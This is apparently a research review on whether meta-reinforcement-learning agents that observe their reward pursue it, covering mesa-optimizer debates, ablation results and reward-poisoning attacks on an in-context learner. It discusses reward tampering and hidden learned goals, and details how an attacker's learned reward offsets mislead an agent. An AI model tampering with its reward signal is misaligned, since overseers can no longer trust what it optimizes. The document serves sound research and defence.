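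Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning. To prove him wrong, a system trained by standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it to maximize reward, would have to choose reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function.

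The 2022 definition did not include the last condition. Under that definition, a maze agent that reliably walked past its target to an empty corner where an experimenter displayed +1 would count as a reward optimizer. It would not clearly meet the new conditions, since it would only be going where the number appears. An experiment on a small reward-reading agent could therefore count against Turner's original thesis without weakening his current prediction.

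### Is the inner loop an optimizer?

An earlier argument, in 2020, was over whether these agents contain an optimizer. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described *learned optimization* as training that produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the training objective. He and his co-authors had introduced the idea in 2019, calling such a model a *mesa-optimizer*. They wrote that, of existing research, the work of Duan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues had come closest to producing one.

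A 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, made a stronger claim. It drew on an interview with Matt Botvinick, then head of neuroscience research at DeepMind and one of Wang's co-authors. Botvinick recalled that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside a recurrent network without his group setting out to build one. The group thought this would happen whenever a system with memory was trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. The post's author considered this tentative evidence that learned optimization would be common.

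Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the result follows from the ordinary theory of partial observability. Any good policy for an unfamiliar bandit must depend on past rewards, and a training method that finds good policies will find one that does. Shah compared this to a Pong agent that looks at the ball to decide where to move. He did not object to calling the result a learning algorithm, but thought readers were treating a predictable result as important evidence. In his view, a policy's good performance in training cannot show whether its weights carry out a search or have stored the right responses.

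Another commenter suggested that a stored response could be very simple. In a task with a choice between images, the policy might pick the image that had earned the most in the last ten steps 90% of the time, and otherwise pick at random. Gwern replied that researchers had found activity inside such networks that tracked the quantities a Bayes-optimal learner needs, which is more than a simple rule would produce. This is a reasonable argument against the network using a crude heuristic, but like any belief state, the activity doesn't show what the agent's goal is.

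The post's author defended the claim with behavioural evidence. Wang and colleagues had designed their two-room task to distinguish model-free from model-based behaviour, and the network behaved like a model-based learner. The author also doubted that a network could reliably find its way through mazes without something that could fairly be called search. However, Wang and colleagues suspected that the network used a fairly simple mechanism in the two-room task, which weakens this evidence.

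Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was not new and gave no information about the model's internal structure. He also thought some learning inside the network was unavoidable. The outer loop gets new information only after the agent has acted, so if acting well requires learning during the trial, the network has to do that learning itself. The author later noted in the post that Shah and Hubinger disagreed with its interpretation.

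The commenter who proposed the image rule also remarked that the reward input is, for the policy, just another part of what it observes. The network does process it that way, but the outer loop tries to raise total reward over a trial, which is not usually true of other observations. A policy that raises that total will do well on every training task, whereas a policy that seeks blue walls will do well only where blue walls lead to reward. This makes reward pursuit a more plausible result of training than an arbitrary goal, though it doesn't show that training produces it.

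### Search, control and planning

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, followed up the debate by distinguishing two forms that learned optimization could take. A learned *searcher* evaluates several options and picks the best. A learned *controller* moves things towards a goal by reacting, as a thermostat does, without comparing options. Demski accepted the objection that the experiments didn't show search. A controller seemed less dangerous to him because it doesn't plan strategically with a model of the world. He still worried about networks that learn an inner reinforcement learning algorithm, which can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour nobody anticipated.

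Demski also questioned whether there is a clear line between adapting and learning. For example, a model with frozen weights might predict the weather in a place where rain tends to continue once it starts. After one rainy day it predicts rain more accurately, which can look like learning from a single example, though the model is only applying a pattern stored in its weights. If the patterns change over time, a good model also has to track those changes, and it starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. Demski said he had no idea whether the reinforcement learning agents had learned such an algorithm or only a very good model of their training tasks.

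The counter that switches arms at zero is a controller in this sense. It keeps displayed reward high as a thermostat keeps its reading near the set temperature. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat's sensor, the thermostat turns off the heating and the room gets cold. This is not evidence that the thermostat values a warm sensor over a warm room, because the sensor is its only source of information about the room and it has no way to detect a false reading. "Fixed response rule" describes a network that works this way better than "reward pursuit" or "reward as evidence" does.

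Whether an RL² network pursues reward would be a more definite question if the network searched over options, because search requires a criterion for scoring them. We could then ask whether it scored them by expected displayed reward or by something like distance to the target.

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) gave the most direct case for expecting search or planning. The article, from an AI safety company, listed four conditions under which RL² arises:

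- observations that correlate with reward
- observations that correlate with past actions
- a memory that persists over time
- a distribution of training tasks

It argued that these are the default conditions in reinforcement learning. Even a single maze becomes a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions, and an agent without internal memory can sometimes store information in its environment instead.

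None of the four conditions requires a reward input. An agent that sees the target, remembers where it has looked and trains on many mazes could learn to adapt within a trial without observing its reward. So, at least outside bandits, RL² agents differ less from reward-blind ones than one might expect from their inputs.

Conjecture's argument for planning starts from the work of Ortega and colleagues. It describes the trained policy as approximating an average over possible tasks, which we can write as

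P(action | history) = Σ_θ P(best action | θ, history) · P(θ | history)

where θ is the hidden task. A network could approximate this by sampling a few likely tasks, working out the best action in each and choosing the action that does best overall. These steps resemble planning. Conjecture called the case weak, since a network could also learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum at once.

The formula also doesn't quite match the goal of reward training. It fits an agent that learns to copy the best action for each task, whereas training on return favours the action with the highest average return given the agent's uncertainty about the task. These can differ, as in the eleven-arm bandit of Wang and colleagues, where one arm reveals which arm is best but never gives the highest reward itself. The formula would give that arm no probability, but the policy with the highest return would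 pull it first. Correcting for this still leaves an average over tasks, so it doesn't undermine Conjecture's suggestion that a planner might emerge.

Readers of *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* also disagreed over whether planning would be learned or hand-coded. One expected learned planning to work much better than hand-coded planning, and another expected it to work much worse. Even if a network did learn to plan, the argument would not show what goal its plans served.

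### Varied training and the goals of a learner

*Physics of RL* (2026) argues that training might favour reward pursuit even if it starts out rare. In its mathematical toy model, the agent attempts each task either by reasoning about how to get reward and acting on that reasoning, or by using a skill specific to that environment. The model tracks how often each approach occurs, how well it works, how quickly it improves, and how far progress in one environment carries over to others.

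With a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it works better from the start or improves fast enough to overtake the local skill. With many environments, improvement in one also helps in others. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills, it dominates given enough varied environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log scale. These results depend on strong assumptions, including that practice at one kind of attempt doesn't improve the other.

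RL² training is varied by design, and a habit of responding to payouts is useful in every bandit, unlike a preference for one arm. The model's logic therefore helps explain why these agents come to rely on their reward input, but it doesn't show whether they pursue reward. Using reward to work out the task carries over between tasks as well as pursuing reward does, so variety would favour both. One reader of *Physics of RL* made a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful in many environments but isn't a form of reward-seeking.

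The model is also hard to apply to small recurrent networks. It defines a reward-seeker as a system that habitually reasons about wanting reward, a definition meant for language models, whose reasoning can appear as text. An RL² network produces no such text, so researchers would need some other sign that it represents reward as something to obtain.

*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes a *target state*, which an agent acts to bring about, from a *success metric*, which a learning process uses to judge how well things went. When training ends, the agent keeps choosing actions but no longer learns from the metric. Agents that learn continually, such as humans, do both at once.

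RL² falls between these cases. Its weights stop changing after training, but its inner loop still uses displayed reward to adjust the agent's behaviour. We could call displayed reward the inner loop's success metric even if high displayed reward is not its target state. In a maze, for example, the network could use the reward to settle on a location and then try to reach that location.

The same ambiguity affects claims about language models. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Is Enough* that reinforcement learning "emerges" in a language model during use, when they prompt it over several rounds and show it numerical rewards. By this they mean that the model's answers improve, and a model can improve in response to a score without wanting a high score.

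### What withholding the reward could change

In 2019, Hubinger proposed training an agent that observes its previous reward. A commenter asked for clearer terms, because "RL agent" can mean either an agent trained by reinforcement learning or one that maximizes reward by definition, such as AIXI, a theoretical idealized agent. Hubinger replied that he always meant the first. The commenter also said that an agent without direct access to its reward at each step seemed less likely to become a reward-maximizer.

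The suggestion is plausible for the displayed reward, since training can't teach a network to respond directly to a number it never receives. If the target is visible, a network that doesn't receive its reward would have to steer by the target or by some other feature of the maze. A network that does receive its reward could rely on that number instead, and might keep following it when it was wrong.

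However, withholding the reward doesn't prevent a network from responding to other signs of success. If a game shows its score on the screen, an agent that sees the screen receives something very close to a reward input. The same point follows more generally from Conjecture's conditions, because an observation that correlates with reward can take over much of the reward's role. The agent might then pursue the real target, the score on the screen, or a sound that usually follows success. To test the suggestion, an experimenter would have to compare otherwise identical agents with and without the reward input, and check what the remaining observations reveal about reward.

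## Experiments that give or withhold the reward input

Researchers can measure what a reward input contributes by training the same agent with and without it. The result depends on what else the agent observes. A bandit agent does no better than guessing without its reward input, but racing agents that never observe reward can adapt to cars they have not driven before.

### The founding results

The first papers mainly aimed to show that agents with a reward input learn well. Duan and colleagues compared RL² with human-designed bandit strategies, using 1,000 new bandits for each combination of arms and pulls. The table gives the average total reward for some of these combinations. The last column places RL² on a scale where random play is 0% and the Gittins index is 100%.

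| Arms | Pulls | Random play | Gittins index | RL² | RL² on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 121% |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 102% |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 99% |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 | 97% |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 88% |

RL² could beat the Gittins index in short trials because the index is optimal for an endless series of pulls in which later rewards count for less, but these trials end after a fixed number of pulls. Duan and colleagues also had to approximate the index. RL² fell furthest behind in the longest trials with the most arms, and Duan and colleagues traced that shortfall to the outer loop.

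The same pattern appeared in random environments with ten states and five actions, where the agent had to learn how much reward each action gives and which state it leads to. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned a reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed method and 100.1 for random play. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7, less than the best hand-designed method's 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think that ten episodes are too few to learn the whole environment, so an agent does better if it starts collecting reward sooner than the hand-designed methods do.

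Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each and then froze its weights. On new bandits, it lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard strategies, but more than the Gittins index. Their curves average the results of the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run might do worse.

Wang and colleagues also varied what the agent could infer from a reward. In one family of bandits, the payout probabilities of the two arms added up to 1, so a payout from one arm was evidence against the other. Agents trained on these bandits did about as well on them as the Gittins index, and better than agents trained on independent arms. In another family, the payout probabilities changed during the trial, quickly in some trials and slowly in others, and the agent could work out which kind of trial it was in only from the rewards. Wang and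 colleagues fitted a standard learning model to the agent's choices and found a higher learning rate in the fast-changing trials, which means the agent had learned to discount old rewards sooner in those trials.

Their most demanding task came from an experiment that Harry Harlow ran on monkeys in 1949. The agent chose repeatedly between two pictures that swapped sides at random. One picture gave a reward of +1 throughout the trial and the other gave −1. With pictures it had never seen in training, the agent guessed once and then always chose correctly, whether its guess had earned +1 or −1. With the better architecture, 43% of training runs reached the best possible score, compared with 26% for a simpler one.

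### Removing the reward input

Wang and colleagues then removed only the reward input. The agent performed at chance on the bandits with independent arms, on the correlated bandits (even the easiest, where one arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%), and on the two-room task.

No network could have done better. Let θ stand for the hidden payout probabilities. Without rewards, the agent's history in a bandit contains only its own past actions and the number of the pull, so the probability of a history is

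P(history | θ) = Πₜ π(aₜ | earlier actions)

The right-hand side does not contain θ. By Bayes' rule,

P(θ | history) = P(θ)

and after 100 pulls the agent knows no more about the arms than it did before the first. Since neither arm is better on average, every policy earns 0.5 per pull, which is what random play earned in the experiments of Duan and colleagues. A larger network or longer training would change nothing.

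In the two-room task the agent also observes which room it enters, but this doesn't help it infer which room gives reward. Each action leads to a given room with the same probability whichever room gives reward, so these probabilities also cancel in Bayes' rule.

A reward-blind agent can do slightly better than chance when the arms are not interchangeable. In the eleven-arm bandit, where the last arm's payout reveals the best arm, the agent's weights can store that the other ten arms pay 1.4 on average and the last only 0.55. A reward-blind agent that avoided the last arm would earn 7 over the five pulls of a trial, compared with 6.6 for random play. An agent that receives its rewards can pull the last arm once and the best arm four times, for an average of 20.55 per trial.

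The removal experiment shows that all in-context learning in these tasks depends on the displayed reward. An agent that pursues reward, one that treats it as evidence and one that follows a fixed response rule would all fall to chance without it, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

### Whether the goal or the environment varies

Outside bandits, an agent usually has observations other than reward to learn from. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes each task by two hidden settings, one for the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions) and one for which outcomes earn reward. An agent can learn about unfamiliar dynamics by acting and observing what happens. If the rewarded outcome varies and no other observation reveals it, the agent needs to observe the reward to learn which outcome earns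 it.

*Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* includes simulated tasks where the agent receives the reward as input and others where it does not. In one task, a point moves around a plane and earns 1 whenever it is close to a goal on a semicircle. The agent observes its own position, but the goal moves between tasks and only the reward reveals it. The paper's reported agent for this task receives the reward. A reward-blind agent could sweep along the semicircle, but it would have no way to detect the goal and stop there.

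In a second task, the goal is always in the same place and a hidden wind varies. The wind pushes the agent by the same amount at every step, so the agent's position changes according to

next position = position + action + wind

An agent can work out the wind by subtraction after a single step. The agent reported for this task receives positions, actions and end-of-episode flags but no reward, and it outperformed a specialized meta-reinforcement learning method that did receive reward.

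A third task requires a running robot to match a hidden target speed. The reward at each step is

−|speed − target| − 0.05 × (size of the action)²

The agent observes its speed and its last action, so it can remove the action penalty from the reward and work out how far its speed is from the target. If it runs at 1.0 and the remaining penalty is 0.5, the target must be 0.5 or 1.5. If it then speeds up to 1.2 and the penalty falls to 0.3, the target is 1.5. Two rewards at different speeds identify the target exactly because each one gives the size of the error.

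*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that removing the previous reward from the observations of its agent's *world model* clearly lowered performance on this task. A world model is a network that learns to predict how the environment will develop. The agent trains on recorded data, and the drop was larger when it had to collect its own experience of a new task than when it received recorded experience. Removing the reward also lowered performance in a version of the task where the reward is usually zero. The paper's explanation is that the pattern of zeros still carries information, much as a search that finds nothing rules out the place searched.

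### Reward as a sensor

Observing reward can also help when the goal never changes, if the reward contains other information that the agent can't observe. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* tests this with a simulated two-legged walker that observes its positions and joint angles but not its velocities. The walker scored 981.6 with observations and past actions as inputs. Adding past rewards raised the score by 37%, to 1,345.0, probably because the reward indicates how fast the walker's body is moving.

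This was the paper's largest effect of the reward input in eight tasks of this kind, and the agent that did best across all eight did not use reward. Without the reward input, scores had a standard deviation of 339 over four training runs, almost as large as the gain. But the reward input also improved performance in other tasks with hidden velocities, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

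The walker does worse at its task without the reward input, but this doesn't show that it desires reward, since a separate velocity sensor might serve it just as well. The same caution applies when interpreting other agents that receive reward as an observation.

### Adapting without a reward input

The clearest examples of agents adapting without reward as an input come from robots and vehicles, where the machine varies but the goal stays the same. The same set of experiments on recurrent agents included simulated robots with hidden densities and friction. Agents that received only observations outperformed a method designed for such problems. The experiments did not test reward as an input on these robots, so we don't know whether it would have helped further.

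Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained agents to drive in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual they were, trained on the most ordinary 80% and tested on the rest. Their method, SPARC, trains two policies at once:

1. An expert policy receives the car's true properties, such as its mass, and learns from reward.
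2. A second policy receives a fixed number of recent observations and actions instead. A part of its network learns to predict the expert's internal summary of the car from this history.

Only the second policy drives in the test. It must work out how the car handles from its recent steering and braking, without receiving the car's properties or any reward. Grooten and colleagues compared it with a memoryless policy and with one that receives the same kind of history but learns from reward alone. They also tested all three on simulated robots in stronger winds than those in training.

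| Test | Memoryless | History, trained by reward alone | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cars completing a lap, Grand Valley | 95.2% | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| Unfamiliar cars completing a lap, Nürburgring | 81.9% | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| Unfamiliar cars completing a lap, Catalunya Rallycross | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Return in unfamiliar wind, HalfCheetah robot | 5,725 | 8,760 | 10,018 |
| Return in unfamiliar wind, Hopper robot | 1,274 | 1,367 | 1,348 |
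| Return in unfamiliar wind, Walker2d robot | 2,496 | 1,535 | 2,528 |

The agent in the middle column is the closest to a reward-blind version of RL², although it uses a fixed window of history rather than a recurrent network. History helped a lot on one robot and on the longest track, but it made the Walker2d robot much worse. SPARC, which had an extra training signal based on the car's true properties, was more consistent. So an agent can adapt without receiving reward as an input, but training on reward alone doesn't reliably teach it to do so.

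Grigsby and colleagues found something similar for a simulated humanoid robot copying recorded human movements while wind and gravity varied. They gave the robot a summary of its recent history, learned by predicting the robot's motion, without reward. This cut its average position error from 132.7 to 121.5. A robot trained and tested without the variation had an error of 117.2.

In 2019, OpenAI solved a Rubik's cube with a robot hand whose recurrent policy did not receive reward as an input. The policy was trained in simulations with randomized physics. When the researchers erased its memory during a simulated run, it handled the cube more slowly for a while and then recovered its speed, as one would expect if the memory held what it had learned about the hand and the cube.

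### When another observation stands in for reward

These agents fit Conjecture's argument that an agent can learn an inner learning algorithm from any observations that correlate with reward. According to the company, the agent first learns to recognize when it is getting closer to valuable states. If its observations also reflect its past actions, it can tell which actions brought it closer, and memory lets it refine this judgement over the trial. Conjecture treated bandits, where only the reward provides this information, as a rare exception.

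Wang and colleagues' two-room task suggests that Conjecture's condition is too weak as stated. In any given trial, the room the agent enters correlates strongly with reward, but the rewarded room changes from trial to trial. An agent without the reward input therefore cannot tell whether room A is the rewarded one, and it performs at chance. For an observation to replace reward, it must relate to reward in the same way across tasks.

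In the wind task, the goal never moves and the agent observes its position, so the network could calculate its own reward at every step. The agent is reward-blind by definition, but a reward input would give it no new information. The agent looking for a goal on the semicircle cannot calculate its reward, because the same position earns 1 in one task and 0 in another.

Many observations fall between these cases. Suppose that the two-pull bandit agent, with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, does not receive its reward but hears a chime after the first pull. The chime correctly indicates a win or a loss with probability c. If the agent repeats its choice after a chime for a win and switches after a chime for a loss, its expected reward on the second pull is

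0.5 + 0.32(2c − 1)

| Accuracy of the chime, c | Expected reward on the second pull |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.756 |
| 1 (same as a reward input) | 0.82 |

None of these agents receives reward as an input, yet the last one acts exactly like an agent that does. The gradient is computed the same way for the chime as for a reward input, so training would make the network sensitive to the chime for the same reason. Whether an agent has a reward input is therefore a poor guide to whether it learns from reward during a trial. A better guide is how much its observations reveal about what the current task rewards.

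### How far the response to reward carries

Most tests of agents that observe reward have so far used new tasks from the same family as the training tasks. Tests on other families could help show what the agents have learned. An agent with a general procedure for raising the reward it observes should cope at least partly with unfamiliar rewards, while an agent that uses reward to recognize one of its training tasks should fail when none of them fits.

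Wang and colleagues trained agents on each of their two-armed bandit families and tested them on the others. Agents trained on correlated arms, whose payout probabilities add up to 1, did worse on independent arms than agents trained on independent arms. If the first arm pays 70% of the time, an agent trained on correlated arms will infer that the other pays 30% and not try it, though it may pay 90%. This failure is not evidence against reward pursuit, because the agent responds sensibly to reward given its false belief about the arms. Agents trained on easier correlated bandits, with payouts of 90% and 10% or 75% and 25%, did as well on the hardest ones (60% and 40%) as agents trained on those. Training on the hardest bandits transferred relatively poorly to the easier ones.

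In *RL³*, Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein (2023) tried to improve generalization by giving a transformer version of RL² an extra input, an estimate of how much reward each action would eventually bring in the present task. A conventional algorithm, separate from the network, computes the estimates. It uses the trial so far to build a table of where each action leads and how much reward it gives, then works out the best plan in that table.

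In bandits with five arms and 500 pulls, adding the estimates as input made little difference. The agent earned 393.2 with them and 392.1 without them. When the payout probabilities came from a different distribution than in training, the scores were 434.9 and 430.2. The difference was large in longer and more complex tasks. In random environments, the standard agent got worse as trials grew beyond 500 steps, while the agent with the estimates kept improving. In grid mazes with slippery and dangerous tiles, the estimates helped in the original mazes and in five altered versions. When the researchers made movement more reliable, both agents improved, but the agent with the estimates gained 80% more points.

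These estimates are based only on the displayed rewards and the environment's transitions. Bhatia and colleagues point out that, late in a trial, the agent can ignore the rest of its history and choose the action with the highest estimate. In effect, they added a hand-built procedure for raising the displayed reward. If RL² had already learned a good general procedure for this, the addition should have helped little, so the gains suggest that RL² had learned something narrower. Part of the gain may instead arise because a network can use a short table of estimates more easily than a very long history.

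Some later agents train on much more varied tasks. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer that receives its previous action and reward on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door. They trained it on 45 of the tasks, each with many goal positions that the agent had to infer from reward. Tasks with large rewards tend to dominate training on many tasks, so the researchers made the updates depend less on the size of the reward. The agent's success rate on the training tasks was more than double the original RL² result after the same amount of experience. But they thought 45 training tasks were too few to realistically expect the agent to learn to adapt to the remaining five.

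The agent generalized to unseen levels of 16 familiar video games. It scored higher on its second attempt at a level than on its first, especially in games that hid part of the screen. In a set of small grid puzzles with written instructions, a second attempt helped in only a few tasks, possibly because the instructions told the agent its goal and left less to learn from the reward.

In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a pre-trained language model, with reinforcement learning on records of Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The model receives its past positions and moves, and a reward of 1 each time it reached the goal. On 50 new maps of the same sizes as in training, it reached the goal about 10% of the time at first and improved by about 900% over the course of the test.

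Some of this improvement would have happened without learning from the history, because the researchers replaced all of the model's moves with random ones at first, then gradually fewer, reaching none by the end of the first 20 episodes. Changing the map after 30 episodes without telling the model was a better test. The model's score dropped and then recovered almost to its previous level, which requires learning from the history. The model also improved on maps larger than any in training, but less.

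Without the random moves, the model did poorly. It often repeated the same path until it ran out of steps, even though that path had never led to a reward. This is partly because the value assigned to the last move of an episode in training was just that move's reward, so no move received credit for what it revealed about the map for later episodes. RL² avoids this by training on the total reward of a trial, and Rentschler and Roberts suggest a similar change. As trained, the model was much better at using a reward it had already found than at looking for one, which is some evidence against describing it as pursuing reward.

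Generalization to entirely new kinds of task has improved in 2026 but remains difficult. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods that train on recorded data and finds that unseen Meta-World tasks are still hard for all of them, though more varied training helps. *METTA* (2026) describes an agent with a long memory whose success rate on unseen families of Meta-World tasks was up to about 40 percentage points higher than other methods' rates. Researchers have also begun to train language models on one set of games and test them on another, as in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026).

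Grigsby and colleagues (2026) measured separately how agents generalize to new environments and to new rewards. Their test is a 9 × 9 grid in which each cell has its own reward and the agent has six episodes to find the best cell and stay there. The researchers can change every cell's reward, and they can rearrange the cells so that a familiar move leads somewhere unexpected. An RL²-style agent generalized better with more training layouts or more reward functions, but it needed many of both to do as well on new tasks as on familiar ones.

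They also note that an agent trained on particular reward functions has an incentive to learn narrow expectations about reward. If training includes only ten reward functions, for example, the agent can do very well by using its first few rewards to identify which of the ten it faces, then going to the best cell, whose position is stored in its weights. An agent trained on thousands of reward functions would find it harder to rely on stored positions and would have more reason to learn to search for high reward.

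Grigsby and colleagues also tested *behaviour foundation models*, which use reward in the opposite way from reward-blind agents. Such a model trains without any reward and learns to carry out many possible objectives. It represents each objective as a list of numbers z, and it predicts that a state s will earn φ(s)·z, where φ(s) is a learned description of the state. In a new task the agent receives rewards and finds the objective that fits them best:

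z* = the z that minimizes Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)·z)²

The agent then follows the policy it has learned for z*. Reward never changes the model's weights and is only evidence about which objective to pursue. In a single fixed environment, these agents adapted to new reward functions without having trained on any, but they failed once training included several environments. MetaBFM combines the two approaches by training both on rewarded tasks and without reward. It matched the RL²-style agent on familiar kinds of task and also generalized to reward functions outside its training set.

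## Experiments that falsify the reward the agent sees

Comparing agents trained with and without a reward input shows how much they need it. To find out how an agent uses this input, an experimenter can train the agent with accurate rewards, freeze its weights, and then give it false rewards.

### Hubinger's proposal

Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed changing the reward an agent observes to test where the agent keeps its goal. The experimenter trains an agent that receives its previous reward as an observation, using a recurrent network or a transformer so that the agent can keep track of rewards over several steps. At test time, the experimenter changes the observed reward and measures whether the agent performs well on the original reward or the new one.

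In the discussion below the proposal, Hubinger wrote that if training has stored the goal in the weights (*internalization*), the agent should either keep doing well by the original reward or do badly by both the original and the new one. The second result would mean that the changed input confused the agent without giving it a new goal. If the agent instead reads its goal from its surroundings (*modeling*), it should do badly by the original reward and well by the new one. Hubinger mainly wanted to know under what circumstances modeling would appear.

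The proposal includes two comparison agents, one that doesn't depend on the displayed reward at all and one that depends on it completely. The first never receives a reward input, so a false display can't affect it. The second sees the next step's reward for every available action before it chooses. In a bandit with payout probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this agent needs no memory, because it can pick whichever arm is about to pay. It earns 1 unless both arms would pay 0, so it averages 0.91 per pull. If the experimenter inverts the display, the agent picks whichever arm is about to pay 0. It then earns 1 only when both arms would pay, and its average falls to 0.09.

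Nobody appears to have published this experiment on RL² agents. The result would depend heavily on their training tasks. If the good arm changes with every trial, inverting the displayed reward should produce Hubinger's modeling outcome, as it does for the two-pull agent. If the same arm is good in every trial, the agent will probably ignore the inversion. Either result would show only that the agent learned a good policy for its training tasks. The test is more informative when the agent could have succeeded in training by either following or ignoring the displayed reward, as in a maze where the target is always visible and the reward always confirms it.

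Hubinger also suggested adding noise to the observed reward, or replacing it with the output of a randomly initialized neural network applied to it. A scrambled display would help clarify what "pursuing the displayed reward" means. Suppose that throughout training a true reward of 1 appears as 0.2 and a true reward of 0 appears as 0.7. Training would still teach the two-pull agent to stay after a true win, so it would stay after seeing 0.2. The agent would depend on the display as much as before, but it wouldn't be trying to make the number high.

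### Corrupting the rewards of an in-context learner

The nearest published experiment comes from security research. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, measured how far an attacker can mislead an in-context learner by changing the rewards it observes at test time. To their knowledge, nobody had studied such attacks in meta-reinforcement learning before.

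Their agent was a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). During training it receives a record of actions and rewards from a random task and learns to predict the best action in that task. An oracle that knows the task supplies the correct action. Unlike in RL², the rewards are only an input, and the weight updates come from the prediction error. At test time the weights are frozen. The agent starts with an empty record and adds each action and displayed reward to it.

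The main experiments used bandits with five arms and 500 pulls. Each arm's average payout was a random number between 0 and 1, and individual payouts varied around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The researchers measured *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. An agent that ignored its rewards would have a regret of about 167, because the best of five arms pays 0.83 on average and a random arm pays 0.5.

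The attacker is a second program that observes the true reward. On each pull,

displayed reward = true reward + φ(arm), with probability ε

displayed reward = true reward, otherwise

where φ(arm) is an offset that the attacker has learned for each arm. A policy gradient method trains the offsets to lower the agent's true reward. The attacker pays a penalty if the offsets are too large overall, which in the main experiments meant that the square root of the sum of their squares exceeded 3.

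An attack within this budget can make a poor arm look better than a good one. Suppose the attacker adds 2 to the reward from an arm that averages 0.2 and subtracts 2 from the reward from an arm that averages 0.9. If it corrupts 40% of pulls on each arm, the poor arm appears to average 1.0 and the good arm 0.1.

Sasnauskas and colleagues compared the agent with Thompson sampling and UCB, and with versions of both that other researchers had designed to withstand corrupted rewards. The table gives the average regret with ε = 0.4. The last column gives each method's regret against an attacker trained against that method.

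| Method | No attack | Random offsets | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 33.9 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| Corruption-robust UCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| DPT after adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

Without an attack, DPT did about as well as the bandit algorithms. The trained attacker raised DPT's regret fivefold and Thompson sampling's more than tenfold. The damage grew with the share of corrupted rewards. Against an attacker trained on Thompson sampling, DPT's regret was 21.9 with 10% of rewards corrupted, 35.1 with 20% and 61.6 with 40%.

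The corruption-robust algorithms helped little at 40% corruption, even though the researchers had tuned them for this setup. Corruption-robust UCB discards the highest and lowest rewards from each arm and averages the rest. Suppose the attacker pushes 40% of an arm's rewards far above the others, and the algorithm discards the top 40% and the bottom 40%. This removes all the false rewards but also the lowest two thirds of the genuine ones, so the remaining rewards average about 0.33 above the arm's true mean. An arm that the attacker pushes down will look about 0.33 worse than it is, so the attacker can reverse the apparent order of two arms whose means differ by up to about 0.65. At 10% corruption, where the algorithm discards much less genuine data, it did slightly better than DPT.

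DPT uses reward almost purely as evidence, since its training targeted only the best action and never favoured a high displayed reward. It still followed the false rewards, because its training records were always accurate and nothing taught it to discount them. So if an RL² agent lost true reward under the same attack, the loss would not be a sign that it pursued the displayed reward.

### What adversarial training changed

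Sasnauskas and colleagues then trained the agent on corrupted rewards. They started with a trained DPT and 200 bandits, each with its own attacker, and repeated the following steps for 20 rounds:

1. The agent acts in every bandit while the attackers corrupt its rewards.
2. The researchers update the attackers to lower the agent's true reward.
3. They update the agent to predict the truly best arm from the corrupted record.

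Regret rose sharply in the first rounds and then fell as the agent learned to compensate. The researchers tested the trained agent against attackers from other training runs, which it had not faced before. Its regret was 24.2, less than half that of ordinary DPT. When there was no attack, its regret was 1.5 higher than ordinary DPT's. It did about as well against attackers trained on other methods, with regrets from 23.8 to 29.8.

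It was no better than ordinary DPT against random offsets, with a regret of 38.7, and it did worse against them than against a trained attacker, probably because a deliberate attack carries information. Genuine rewards in these bandits are almost never above 2, so an agent that observes a reward of 2.2 can tell that it is false. If attackers usually inflate the rewards of bad arms, the false reward is also evidence that the arm is bad. Random offsets are unrelated to which arm is best.

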